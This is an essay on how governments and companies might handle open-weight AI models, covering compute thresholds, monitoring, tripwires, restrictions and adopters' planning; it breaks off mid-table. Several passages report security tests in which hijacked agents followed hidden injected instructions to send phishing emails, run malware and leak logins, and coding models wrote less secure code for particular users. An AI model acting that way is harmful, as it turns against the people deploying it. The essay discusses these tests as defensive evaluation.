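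Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the definitions still fit and recommend changes to the legislature. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the definitions are to apply, and whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. These criteria favour compute over most alternatives. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the 10^26 figure will stay until legislators amend it.

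The European Commission can change its threshold but has no deadline for doing so. California's department does have a deadline, but it lacks the power to make changes. A better clause would let an agency amend the threshold, require it to decide every year whether to do so, and make it publish its reasons even when it changes nothing. Regular dates would also help with the conflict Bertuzzi identifies between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable, because companies would know when a change might come.

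Even a yearly revision comes too late for an open model that someone publishes just before the line moves. Legislators can allow for this by setting the line lower than they currently need. If an ability takes C operations today, the amount needed halves every h months, and the next revision takes effect in L months, the line has to be no higher than

C ÷ 2^(L/h)

For the ability in the earlier example, C is 4 × 10^26. Suppose the agency decides in 12 months and the procedure takes another six, so L is 18. With a halving time of eight months, the threshold should be about 8.4 × 10^25. Halving times of 5 to 14 months give thresholds from 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26. A cautious legislator would choose the lowest threshold, even though it catches more harmless models. That is tolerable if the law only requires a test or a report from their developers.

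### Other things a law could measure

| Measure | When it is known | Why it goes out of date | Difficulty with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | More efficient training, distillation | Misses narrow models and small but harmful changes |
| Capability tests | Shortly before release | Better tools, cheating, tests that become too easy | Testers have to retrain the model as an attacker would |
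| Number of users | After release | The whole market grows | Nobody can count users of downloaded copies |
| Developer's revenue | Before training | Inflation, growth of the industry | Small firms and individuals can publish dangerous models |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what legislators care about. A model that can break into a browser crosses the same threshold whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^26, so more efficient training doesn't make the threshold obsolete. But a score depends on the testers' tools and effort. If a law specified only a score above 60%, a developer could test with outdated tools and report a low score, so the law, or an agency acting under it, has to specify the tools and effort that testing requires.

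A capability threshold also becomes less useful for picking out risky models once many open models exceed it. Another release above the threshold then adds little risk, but its developer has the same duties as the first developer to exceed it. Legislators could address this by requiring a comparison with existing open models as well as an absolute score.

A threshold based on user numbers works for hosted services. One of the AI Act's criteria for designating a model is a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model. A downloadable model may have no registered users. An agency could count downloads instead, but only after the weights are public.

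Revenue is a good guide to which companies can afford compliance, and California uses it mainly for that, but it is little help in identifying dangerous models. Z.ai is far smaller than Google, yet its GLM-5.3 built working exploits for Firefox.

The most durable rule would probably combine several triggers for testing, so that no single number decides whether a developer may publish. A model would need an independent test before release if its training compute exceeded a low threshold, if it learned mainly from data in a listed hazardous field, or if it beat the best open model on a general index. The test results would then determine what the developer has to do. The index would not have triggered a test of gpt-oss, which scored below Qwen3 Thinking when OpenAI released it. A compute threshold of 10^24 operations would have triggered one, even if the training chips had run at only a third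 of full speed.

Such a rule would burden small developers and non-profit groups, so the government might have to pay for their tests. It also couldn't cover the thousands of altered versions that individuals publish, because no agency could test them all, so the test of the original model would have to include the kinds of retraining those individuals are likely to do.

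## Should governments monitor, set conditions in advance, or restrict now?

Even if a law requires developers to test their models, a government still has to decide what to do about open models whose dangers nobody can yet measure. It can monitor and prepare, commit now to act if certain conditions are met, or forbid some releases immediately. A government that only monitors may learn of a danger after the weights are public. One that sets conditions may choose the wrong ones. If it restricts releases, its citizens may lose useful models while foreign developers publish similar ones.

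### NTIA's plan to watch and prepare

In its July 2024 report to the president, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA rejected both immediate restriction and a hands-off policy. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act when the evidence crosses one.

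To collect evidence, officials would keep a list of possible dangers, including unlikely ones. For each danger, they would choose one or more leading indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. A leading indicator is a sign of what open models will soon be able to do. The most obvious is what closed models can do now, so NTIA wanted audits of the leading closed models, compulsory where the law allowed. An indicator can also be social or physical, such as how many people use a system, or how easily someone can buy materials that would be dangerous in combination with AI.

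In the second step, officials would measure the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the capability gap from a government's perspective. In the third step, they could restrict access to weights, but only if the added risk substantially outweighed the added benefit. They could also take other measures, such as controlling dangerous materials or improving email filters against phishing.

The browser exploits of 2026 show how an indicator might have worked. Suppose officials had set a threshold of 40 complete exploits in ExploitBench's 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview would have crossed it in April and the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. If somebody had run the test in April, officials would have had about four months to help browser makers get fixes to users faster. However, it is easier to choose the right test and threshold in hindsight.

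NTIA decided against restricting releases in 2024, mainly because a ban would stop people from gathering the evidence needed to judge the ban. A chapter of its report, *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, adds that models were changing too fast for anyone to say whether open ones did more harm than good overall. Experts from AI companies, universities and civil society broadly agreed at a meeting held in April 2024 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The resulting paper, *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), tentatively found no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have.

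The argument about evidence is only partly convincing. Officials can study closed models to learn what an ability makes possible. They need open releases to learn who benefits from having a private copy, but they can't see much of the misuse of those copies.

NTIA also says its plan preserves the option to restrict weights later, but this is true only for models that nobody has released, so the plan depends on the government acting within the runway. If officials needed one month to test a new closed model, two to decide what to do and three to put a rule into force, then by AISI's estimates of the gap they would be two months late for short hacking tasks and barely in time for long simulated attacks. NTIA's inquiry took about nine months from the executive order to the report.

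NTIA admitted that its report gives "relatively little insight" into future releases. It warned that without better research and monitoring, evidence that would justify restrictions might arrive only after someone had built or released the dangerous models. It also said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. A government that adopts the plan without hiring people to test the models has in practice chosen openness. NTIA also noted that if officials monitor badly, they may spend a lot of public money without reducing the risk much.

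### What the Trump administration kept

President Trump revoked the executive order behind NTIA's report six months after the report came out. His administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source*, one section encourages open-source and open-weight AI, and the plan asks federal agencies to work with researchers on developing, adopting and evaluating AI. The administration had moved towards promoting openness, which NTIA thought would make it harder for the government to understand new dangers.

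Some of the monitoring continued anyway. CAISI replaced the AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to do much of the testing. In 2025, CAISI ran a comparison close to the one NTIA had asked for. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

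The US government turned next to closed models. On 3 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that required a framework for testing advanced models before release. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials previewed the framework on 4 August to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Participation is voluntary, and the White House is not publishing the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House, reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The framework also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they are released.

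The exclusion applies to American open models as well as Chinese ones, though some coverage described it as an exemption for Chinese models. *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models from govt safety* (Fung, 2026), for example, relays a Bloomberg report that the government would not test Chinese open-weight models under the framework, which is correct but incomplete. The exclusion may not last, since Mitchell reports that officials told the industry at the same meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open weights.

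| What NTIA recommended in 2024 | What the record shows by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audit leading closed models as an early sign of what open ones will do | A voluntary framework with an unpublished text |
| Test some open models before their weights are public | Outside the framework; extension under discussion |
| Compare open models with closed ones | CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones and tested Kimi K3 with AISI |
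| Keep a list of risks with indicators, thresholds and responses | No public list |
| Encourage the benefits of openness | A section of the AI Action Plan |
| Coordinate with other countries | The joint test of Kimi K3 |

The exclusion makes little difference to Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at a lobbying firm, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on developers cooperating voluntarily. CAISI can also test K3 without Moonshot AI's permission by downloading the weights. The exclusion matters more for American open models, because a test can stop a release only if it happens before publication.

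The framework serves one of NTIA's purposes. If the government tests the best closed models, it will learn what open models are likely to do a few months later. But outsiders can't tell which result, if any, would lead the government to act. If the framework became compulsory, the exclusion of open models would also give developers that wanted to avoid testing a reason to publish their weights.

The events of that summer showed how much less a government can do about open weights than about closed models. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the US government switched off Anthropic's most powerful model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that on 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models had to meet the same standards as American ones and that he would look into them in the coming weeks. It also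 notes that there were no detailed safety standards for American models at the time. Moonshot AI published K3's weights six days after Bessent's remarks.

### The British and Chinese records

The UK also relies on monitoring, and has arguably done it better. AISI publishes estimates of the gap between open and closed models, which measure NTIA's runway. But the UK is less prepared to act on what it finds. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no British framework aimed at open weights as of July 2025. They expected an AI bill that year, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier models. AISI can therefore warn software makers and other governments, but its findings don't trigger any legal duty for developers.

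China's government has let its companies publish freely. Its 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues say that they concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and include little about testing for unexpected abilities. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes China as having gone "all in" on open AI. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors for their best products. As people adopt the models and build on them, the models improve and attract more users. By March 2026, users had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.

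This policy could change. Özcan and colleagues noted in 2025 that people were asking whether Beijing might limit open releases to protect national interests. Its motive would probably be to deny foreigners an advantage, much as the US might want to keep its own best models closed. Chinese developers published Kimi K3 in July 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August, so there is little sign of such a limit. Foreign governments can probably expect more Chinese open models for now, but they can't be sure for how long.

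### Tripwires

A tripwire is a condition, set in advance, that requires a specific response once it is met. A company's review trigger, by contrast, only reopens a decision. For example, a law could require that once any closed model passes a certain biology test, developers must have any similar model independently examined before publishing its weights.

A government that uses tripwires can debate the level that triggers a response before any company's product depends on the outcome, which saves time when it later needs to act. But it must already have the legal power to respond when a tripwire is crossed. Bateman and colleagues suggest drafting federal laws now, in case a court decision or a catastrophe suddenly creates the political will to pass them.

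Their paper leaves several questions about tripwires open: how well existing thresholds work, what form a threshold should take, and which responses should be available. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish risk thresholds and plans for dealing with the risks. Bateman and colleagues credit such thresholds with raising the status of safety testing inside companies. But most of the published thresholds were abstract, and each company would have to enforce its own, against its commercial interest.

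According to the paper, a numerical condition is definite but can mislead while testing is so immature, whereas a condition described in words is easier to adapt but lets the developer interpret it. The paper calls for more work on combining the two. As a response, it favours "precautionary friction", which means staged release or structured access before any weights become public. It also recommends stronger defences against biological and computer attacks, and exercises in which officials rehearse a decision.

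Better tests may not end the argument. Bateman and colleagues report that some experts expect tests to show how close models are to being dangerous, while others think people will keep disputing where the danger begins. They add that companies with an interest in delay could exploit the tests' flaws, as happened with tobacco and greenhouse gases. A government could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand how to treat an inconclusive result. If it counts as a pass, developers have a reason to keep the tests weak. Treating it as crossing the tripwire gives them a reason to pay for better tests, but will delay some harmless models.

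A badly chosen tripwire may be worse than none, because officials may be reassured when it isn't triggered. A tripwire tied to a single serious event would also miss the gradual harms described in the paper.

### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary* makes a more definite proposal, that a model should be as open as its developer can show to be safe. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download it, as with medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, much like a trusted research environment. Some future models might not fit any safe tier, and most of the world would then have no access to them.

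Özcan and colleagues argue for common standards by comparing two releases from 2025. Anthropic thought its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open model R1, after an update in May, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined measure of general ability, and DeepSeek had published it with few constraints. Özcan and colleagues admit that these general tests don't match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 may have been less dangerous than the comparison suggests. Without a common test, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had been too cautious or DeepSeek too careless.

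The tier for vetted researchers looks weak, as the leak of the first LLaMA suggests. Suppose 200 researchers receive a model and each has an independent 1% chance a year of losing or leaking the files. The chance of at least one leak within a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A sandbox is much safer for a model whose leak would be serious.

Under the scheme, government AI safety institutes would be mainly responsible for setting the thresholds, working with experts in fields such as biology and chemistry. A government could also pair its institute with security agencies that hold classified information. This would improve the tests, but Bateman and colleagues warn that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to trust the methods, and that very few governments can carry out useful evaluations.

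American states may set conditions of this kind before the federal government does. Axios reports that Anthropic supported a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and public reports on the findings, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that don't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements.

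### Trading antitrust protection for open releases

American AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the copying of their models by Chinese competitors. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes requiring companies that claim this protection to publish capable open-weight models in return, on a predictable schedule and once each has passed an independent risk evaluation.

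This appeals to people who build on American models, because companies now publish weights when it suits them and nobody can plan around the next release. It also gives developers a reason to accept outside tests without a law that compels everyone. The burden on the government is fairly small, since it mainly needs competent evaluators and a way to withdraw the protection from a company that breaks its promise.

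Finding suitable models is difficult. The Manhattan Institute says they must be strong enough to beat Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the developer's intellectual property. It thinks some models can meet all three conditions, but the range may be narrow. A model that beats every open rival advances the open frontier, at least in general ability, so it may also add risk. The release schedule could also put pressure on evaluators, because a failed test would delay a release that the public and the government were expecting. Setting a fixed date for the decision, without promising a release, would reduce that pressure.

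The proposal depends on the claim that Chinese open models are worse for their users. CAISI found that, under common jailbreaks, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American reference models. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were also 12 times more likely on average to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. A criminal with the weights can remove refusals from any open model, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to what such a person could do. The hidden-instruction result matters more to ordinary businesses, which want their agents to resist attack. OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights are also public, did at least as well as every DeepSeek model on that test, so the weakness doesn't come from publishing weights.

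### Who wants restrictions, and on what

Hardly anyone in the dispute of 2026 publicly asked for a general ban on open weights. The narrower measures under discussion would have very different effects. In July, the Trump administration was weighing action that included sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some officials also reportedly wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese models. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, proposes safety standards that would apply to any model, open or closed, regardless of its origin. The essay predicts that no Chinese model would currently come close to passing.

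NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, can issue such standards but can't make them binding. Just Security expects buyers to require them instead. For example, one NIST guideline on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts. NTIA's *Recommendations* lists stronger measures, from requiring a licence before release to banning distribution completely, and suggests that existing export control law might authorise some of them.

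| Measure | Danger it could reduce | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on American companies using Chinese weights | Faulty or manipulated code in American products | Criminals, who would ignore the ban |
| Sanctions on laboratories accused of distillation | Copying of closed models | Independently trained models, and copies already public |
| Licence or test before an American developer publishes | Misuse of the next American model | Foreign models |
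| Duty on hosting platforms to remove a model | Casual misuse | File-sharing networks and foreign hosts |
| Limits on sales of AI chips to China | Training of stronger Chinese models | Existing models, and more efficient training |

There is some evidence for the danger in the first row. The Manhattan Institute cites a June 2026 report by the consulting firm Booz Allen, in which three of four Chinese coding models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. There is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden fault in a model. But nobody can reliably check a model's weights for such faults, so a rule against Chinese models in power stations or government software might still be sensible, though it wouldn't need to cover every American company.

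Amodei makes the same distinction in a post for Anthropic, published days after the July industry letter. He opposes banning open-weight models, and says stopping American businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about misuse, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He worries more about authoritarian governments gaining the strongest AI, which could happen even if they never publish the model. He asks for limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

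*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter published by Microsoft, has more than 270 signatories by the company's count. They acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that a developer loses control of the weights after release. But they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to pay for computing power, data and evaluation tools that researchers and start-ups can share. Their strongest argument against restricting open models is that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that if everyone relied on a few providers, each would be a single point of failure.

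The letter's signatories and Amodei disagree most clearly about timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants models tested before release to determine whether they add risk. Once weights are published, proof of harm may come too late to matter. But tests can only predict harm, and a government that acts on predictions will sometimes block a model that would have caused no harm.

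The strongest argument for restricting early comes from biology. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, a few months of lead time would not help defenders, and the only effective measure is to keep this ability out of open models. He presents this as a worry that tests should examine, and nobody has shown that a current open model can provide such help.

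A mistaken restriction would harm many people. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can study and modify open models more freely than closed ones. Smaller companies would pay more for AI and depend on fewer suppliers. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argues that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models.

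Commercial interests explain only some of these positions. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits from any model that creates demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. Yet OpenAI signed the letter within days of warning Washington about powerful open models. Its president, Greg Brockman, had already indicated to Fortune (2026) that he didn't support a ban on Chinese models. A company can warn about the risks and oppose a ban without contradicting itself, especially since the letter objects only to "premature" restrictions.

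### What one government can achieve alone

A government can stop its own developers from publishing a model, but this delays public access to its capabilities only until someone abroad publishes an equally capable model. If an American company would release a model on 1 March 2027 and a Chinese company would release its equal on 1 May, an American ban would delay access by two months. The delay would be a year if the nearest foreign rival were a year behind, but that was not the case in 2026. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads and American models for 36.5%, according to Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute.

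The number of foreign developers matters as much as how far behind they are. For example, five of them might be able to match the American model within six months, each with a 20% chance of publishing an equal model by then. If they decide independently, the chance that none publishes is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so an American ban would probably stop working within six months. If an agreement kept three of the five from publishing, the chance would rise to 0.8^2, or 64%. In practice developers copy one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the example shows why even a partial agreement can be worth having. NTIA also concluded that how well restrictions work depends in significant part on other countries taking a similar approach.

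A government acting alone can do more if it doesn't try to control who has the weights. It can test foreign open models as soon as they are released and publish the results. It can require DNA suppliers in its own country to screen orders, help software makers deliver fixes faster, and refuse to buy models that fail its standards. These measures help against every model, including those from countries that ignore its rules. They depend more on ordinary administrative capacity than on new powers over speech or trade, so a small country could manage some of them.

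The US can also limit distillation and access to chips, because American companies supply many of the best chips and closed models. Amodei argues that Chinese companies can't build stronger models than American ones without American chips, and that distillation brings them to within a few months of the frontier. If so, limiting both would give every government more time. He has an obvious interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and the signatories of the industry letter point out that distillation is also a standard and legitimate technique. A broad rule against it could stop American developers from publishing models that involve no theft. Limits on chips also work slowly and don't affect weights that are already public.

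Guarding against the worst biological dangers would still require an agreement with China. Amodei says mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks Beijing might cooperate on this one subject because an engineered epidemic would threaten China too. Such an agreement would need a shared test and a way to check that each side applies it. Each government could test the other's open models after release, but by then a dangerous model would already be public. To prevent that, each side would have to let outsiders examine its unreleased models or trust the other side's results.

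## How can companies and individuals who build on open models plan ahead?

Most companies that use open-weight models have no say in what developers and governments decide. They often learn of a new licence or a proposed ban from the news, after they have built a product on the model. They can still prepare, because they can count on some things once they have downloaded a model.

### What a stored copy guarantees

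A company that stores its own copy of a model's weights can keep running that version for as long as it has suitable hardware and software. Some licences, including the common open-source licence Apache 2.0, grant permission permanently, so the developer can't withdraw it from people who keep to the terms.

Users of closed models have to switch whenever the supplier retires a version. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave six months' notice for these models, and that customers' fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day. GPT-5 will have been available for about 16 months. A firm that sends GPT-5 mini 100 million input tokens a month and receives 20 million output tokens pays $65. OpenAI's recommended replacement would cost it $200, though a new model at $20 might be good enough. Google will instead redirect requests for two Gemini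 2.5 models to newer models from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), so a customer's software will keep working but its answers may change.

TecAdmin adds that an open model on your own server never gets retired. You can keep the file, but nobody is obliged to fix the model's faults, publish a successor or offer the next version under the same licence. The adopter also takes over work that the supplier of a closed model would do. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open models at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise.

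### Meta's changes of course

Meta's Llama models made it the best-known American developer of open weights. In 2026 it changed its release policy several times.

| Date | Model | Access | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Download | Free commercial use, with special terms above 700 million users |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Meta's own products, plus a private API preview for chosen partners | Closed |
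| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Download | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Download | Meta's own licence, with limits on some commercial uses |

Fortune (2026) called the April model even more proprietary than rivals' paid ones, because few outsiders could get access. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, but that was too uncertain for companies to plan a schedule around. Firms that already had Llama weights could keep using them, but they waited four months for Muse Glimmer, which Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes as a model distilled from Muse to run on people's own machines. Anyone who needed a large model from Meta waited six months.

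An adopter could hardly have predicted this sequence. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside Glimmer and criticised American restrictions that he said benefit foreign laboratories. A firm that left Meta's models in April because it thought the company had given up on openness would have been wrong by August.

Meta's licence terms changed too. In *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026), Amanda Brock, head of the industry body OpenUK, welcomed Glimmer's licence as a true open-source one without commercial restrictions, though she added that the model isn't fully open source because Meta released only the weights. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced "limited commercial terms" for the larger model. According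 to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, the main term is that a business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue, counting its affiliates, needs a separate agreement before it offers the model or its outputs to others through an API.

If a large company buys a start-up with $3 million in revenue, the start-up could immediately need Meta's agreement to offer a model it had been offering freely, because affiliates count toward the limit.

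Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open before the full evaluation report, which it has promised to publish later. Meta says the model met the release thresholds of its own safety framework. A cautious adopter can download the model to secure a copy and wait for the report before using the model with customers.

### Cursor's two supply problems

A change of ownership can also cut off access to a closed model, as nearly happened to users of Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from several companies. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models because it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. OpenAI's contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of control. It proposed a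 cutoff on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, which it said was the most the contract provided. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime.

The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without giving a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that a new agreement on 2 December kept the models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, and added OpenAI's most advanced ones. The companies have said little about the agreement's new protections, so users can't judge whether the dispute could recur.

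Developers who relied on OpenAI's models in Cursor therefore spent 96 days unsure whether they would keep access. As a partial fallback, they could have kept using supported models with their own API keys, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026). A team that had already tested another model could more safely wait for the outcome. OpenAI couldn't have made the same threat about gpt-oss, because anyone can run it without a contract.

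Cursor had a different problem with open weights. It had built its coding model, Composer 2, on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, which relays a CNBC report. The committees proposed banning such models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts. Cursor still has the weights but may lose customers if it uses them.

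The danger is more direct for companies that sell access to Kimi K3, because its licence requires them to have a commercial agreement with Moonshot AI. The newsletter Interconnected points out that if the US government put Moonshot on a sanctions list, an American host with such an agreement would be doing business illegally. Companies could avoid this particular problem by choosing a model whose licence doesn't require a contract.

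### Knowing which models are in use

Software companies already keep a list called a software bill of materials, which names every component in a program with its version and supplier. When someone reports a flaw in a component, the company can check the list to see whether its program uses that component. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for such lists, now have fields for AI models.

An entry for a model should give its exact version, where the file came from, the licence as it stood on the day of download, the program that runs the model, and every product that depends on it. The entry should also name any earlier models that the model was built from, because a federal contractor that had written down only "Composer 2" might not realise that a ban on Chinese models could affect it.

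The company then needs to check that each file is the one the developer published. The usual way is to compare the file's hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, with the developer's. If the two match, the files are the same. The developer's hash should come from a separate source, because an intruder who replaces a file on a web page can also replace the hash beside it. A matching hash doesn't show that the model is safe. Files in some older formats can also run hidden code when a program loads them, while the newer safetensors format stores only numbers.

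Many people download copies that someone else has compressed. A compressed copy has a different hash from the original, so a company can't check it against the developer's hash. It is safer to download the original and compress it in-house.

For most firms, two copies of the model's weights stored in different places are enough. Each copy should include the licence, the settings and the version of the software that ran the model, because weights are of little use if nobody can work out how to run them. A copy of gpt-oss-120b takes up about 61 GiB, which fits on a cheap disk.

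Any change to a model's weights, its settings or the software that runs it can alter its answers, so a company needs repeatable tests. Suppose a company has 200 tasks from its own past work, and its model solves 160 of them before an update and 150 after. The drop from 80% to 75% could be luck if the company had used different tasks each time, but it used the same ones. The new version failed 12 tasks that the old one solved and solved only 2 that the old one failed. If the update had made no difference, a split that lopsided against the new version would occur less than 1% of the time, so the company should go back to the old version.

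The company should run the same tasks on a replacement model, preferably from a different developer, so that one developer's change of policy doesn't affect both models. Finally, one named person should follow vulnerability reports for the models and the software that runs them. Flaws in the software usually get fixed, but the company may have to work around a flaw in the model itself because it may never get a fix.

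### Security tests by others, and your own

Published tests can help a company choose a model if they measure something that matters to the company. For anyone building agents, the most useful part of CAISI's 2025 test of DeepSeek's models is the section on hidden instructions. The testers hid instructions in material that an agent would read while doing an ordinary task, and agents built on DeepSeek's models followed them far more often than agents built on American models did. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

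CAISI's jailbreak results matter much more to a company that offers a public chatbot, where strangers will try the same jailbreaks, than to a firm whose only users are its twelve employees.

Booz Allen found that a user's stated employer can affect the security of a model's code. A company can also test for this by giving a model the same programming task with and without the customer's name and comparing the code.

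None of these results shows how a model will behave with a particular company's tools, so the company has to run some attacks itself. If it tries 300 hidden instructions and none works, it can be about 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than 1% of the time. But even at a 1% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The company should therefore also limit what a hijacked agent could do, for example by blocking its internet access and requiring a person to approve changes to files.

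### Publishing a modified version

Someone who fine-tunes a model and puts the result online becomes a supplier to other adopters, who will want details about the model for their own inventories. On the model's page, the publisher should name the exact base model, describe the added training data, and show test results from before and after fine-tuning. The tests should check whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The publisher should also explain who the model is for, where it fails, and how to report a problem.

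Anyone who modifies an open model has to follow the base model's licence. Apache 2.0 requires them to pass on the licence and mark the files they changed. Financial Express says developers may train variants of Muse Spark Open or distil smaller models from it, but Meta's revenue limit still applies to selling access.

Hugging Face gives uploaders a form for much of this information, but they can leave most of it blank. It also lets them gate access to a model, which makes sense if the new version is noticeably better at something harmful or if only certain professionals should use it. But gated weights can leak, as the first LLaMA's did, so modifiers shouldn't upload a model unless they could accept it becoming public. This applies especially to a model trained on private records, which it may repeat word for word. The host may also restrict the model later, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan.

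Under EU rules, anyone who modifies a model can take on some of the original developer's duties. According to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification changes the model significantly. The suggested test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The modifier's duties, such as documenting the new training data, then cover only the modification.

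Few individuals will come near that line. Fine-tuning on eight H100 chips for 48 hours takes at most about 1.4 × 10^21 operations. Training gpt-oss-120b took up to 7.6 × 10^24, and a third of that is about 1,800 times the fine-tuning total. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines use a third of a fixed threshold instead. For ordinary general-purpose models, that third is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or 24 times the fine-tuning total.

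The compute threshold can miss dangerous changes, since removing a model's refusals takes very little computation. Someone who modifies a model can also take on legal duties because of its intended use. Under the AI Act, for example, a person who adapts a general model to rank job applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system, however little training the change took.

### One firm's plan for 2027 and 2028

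Suppose a twelve-person firm in Lisbon writes software for manufacturers whose contracts forbid sending code to outside servers. The firm chooses Muse Glimmer, which needs about 60 GB at two bytes per weight, so it fits on one 80 GB GPU. The model's replacement is gpt-oss-120b, which comes from a different company and runs on the same GPU. The workloads and limits below are invented.

| When | Work | Staff days |
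|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Write the inventory, check hashes, store two copies, collect 200 test tasks | 8 |
| March 2027 | Test the replacement and write down how to switch | 4 |
| Every quarter from April 2027 | Check licences, vulnerability reports and customers' rules | 7 in total |
| September 2027 | Fine-tune Glimmer on the firm's code, repeat all tests, try 300 hidden instructions | 6 |
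| January 2028 | Restore a stored copy on an empty machine and rehearse the switch | 3 |
| June 2028 | Compare Glimmer with the best new models | 5 |
| December 2028 | Review the hardware and write the next plan | 2 |

The plan takes 35 days, less than 1% of the staff's working time over two years. Preparing a replacement, including the rehearsal, takes seven of those days and is the easiest item to question. If a forced switch would take 25 days without preparation and 5 with it, the seven days save time on average only if the chance of a forced switch within two years is above 35%. For a closed model that its supplier retires after 16 months, a switch is nearly certain. The firm has its own copy of Glimmer, so the chance may well be lower, and the firm could reasonably skip the rehearsal but should keep the rest of the plan.

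The firm also decides in advance what would make it depart from the timetable.

| Event | Response |
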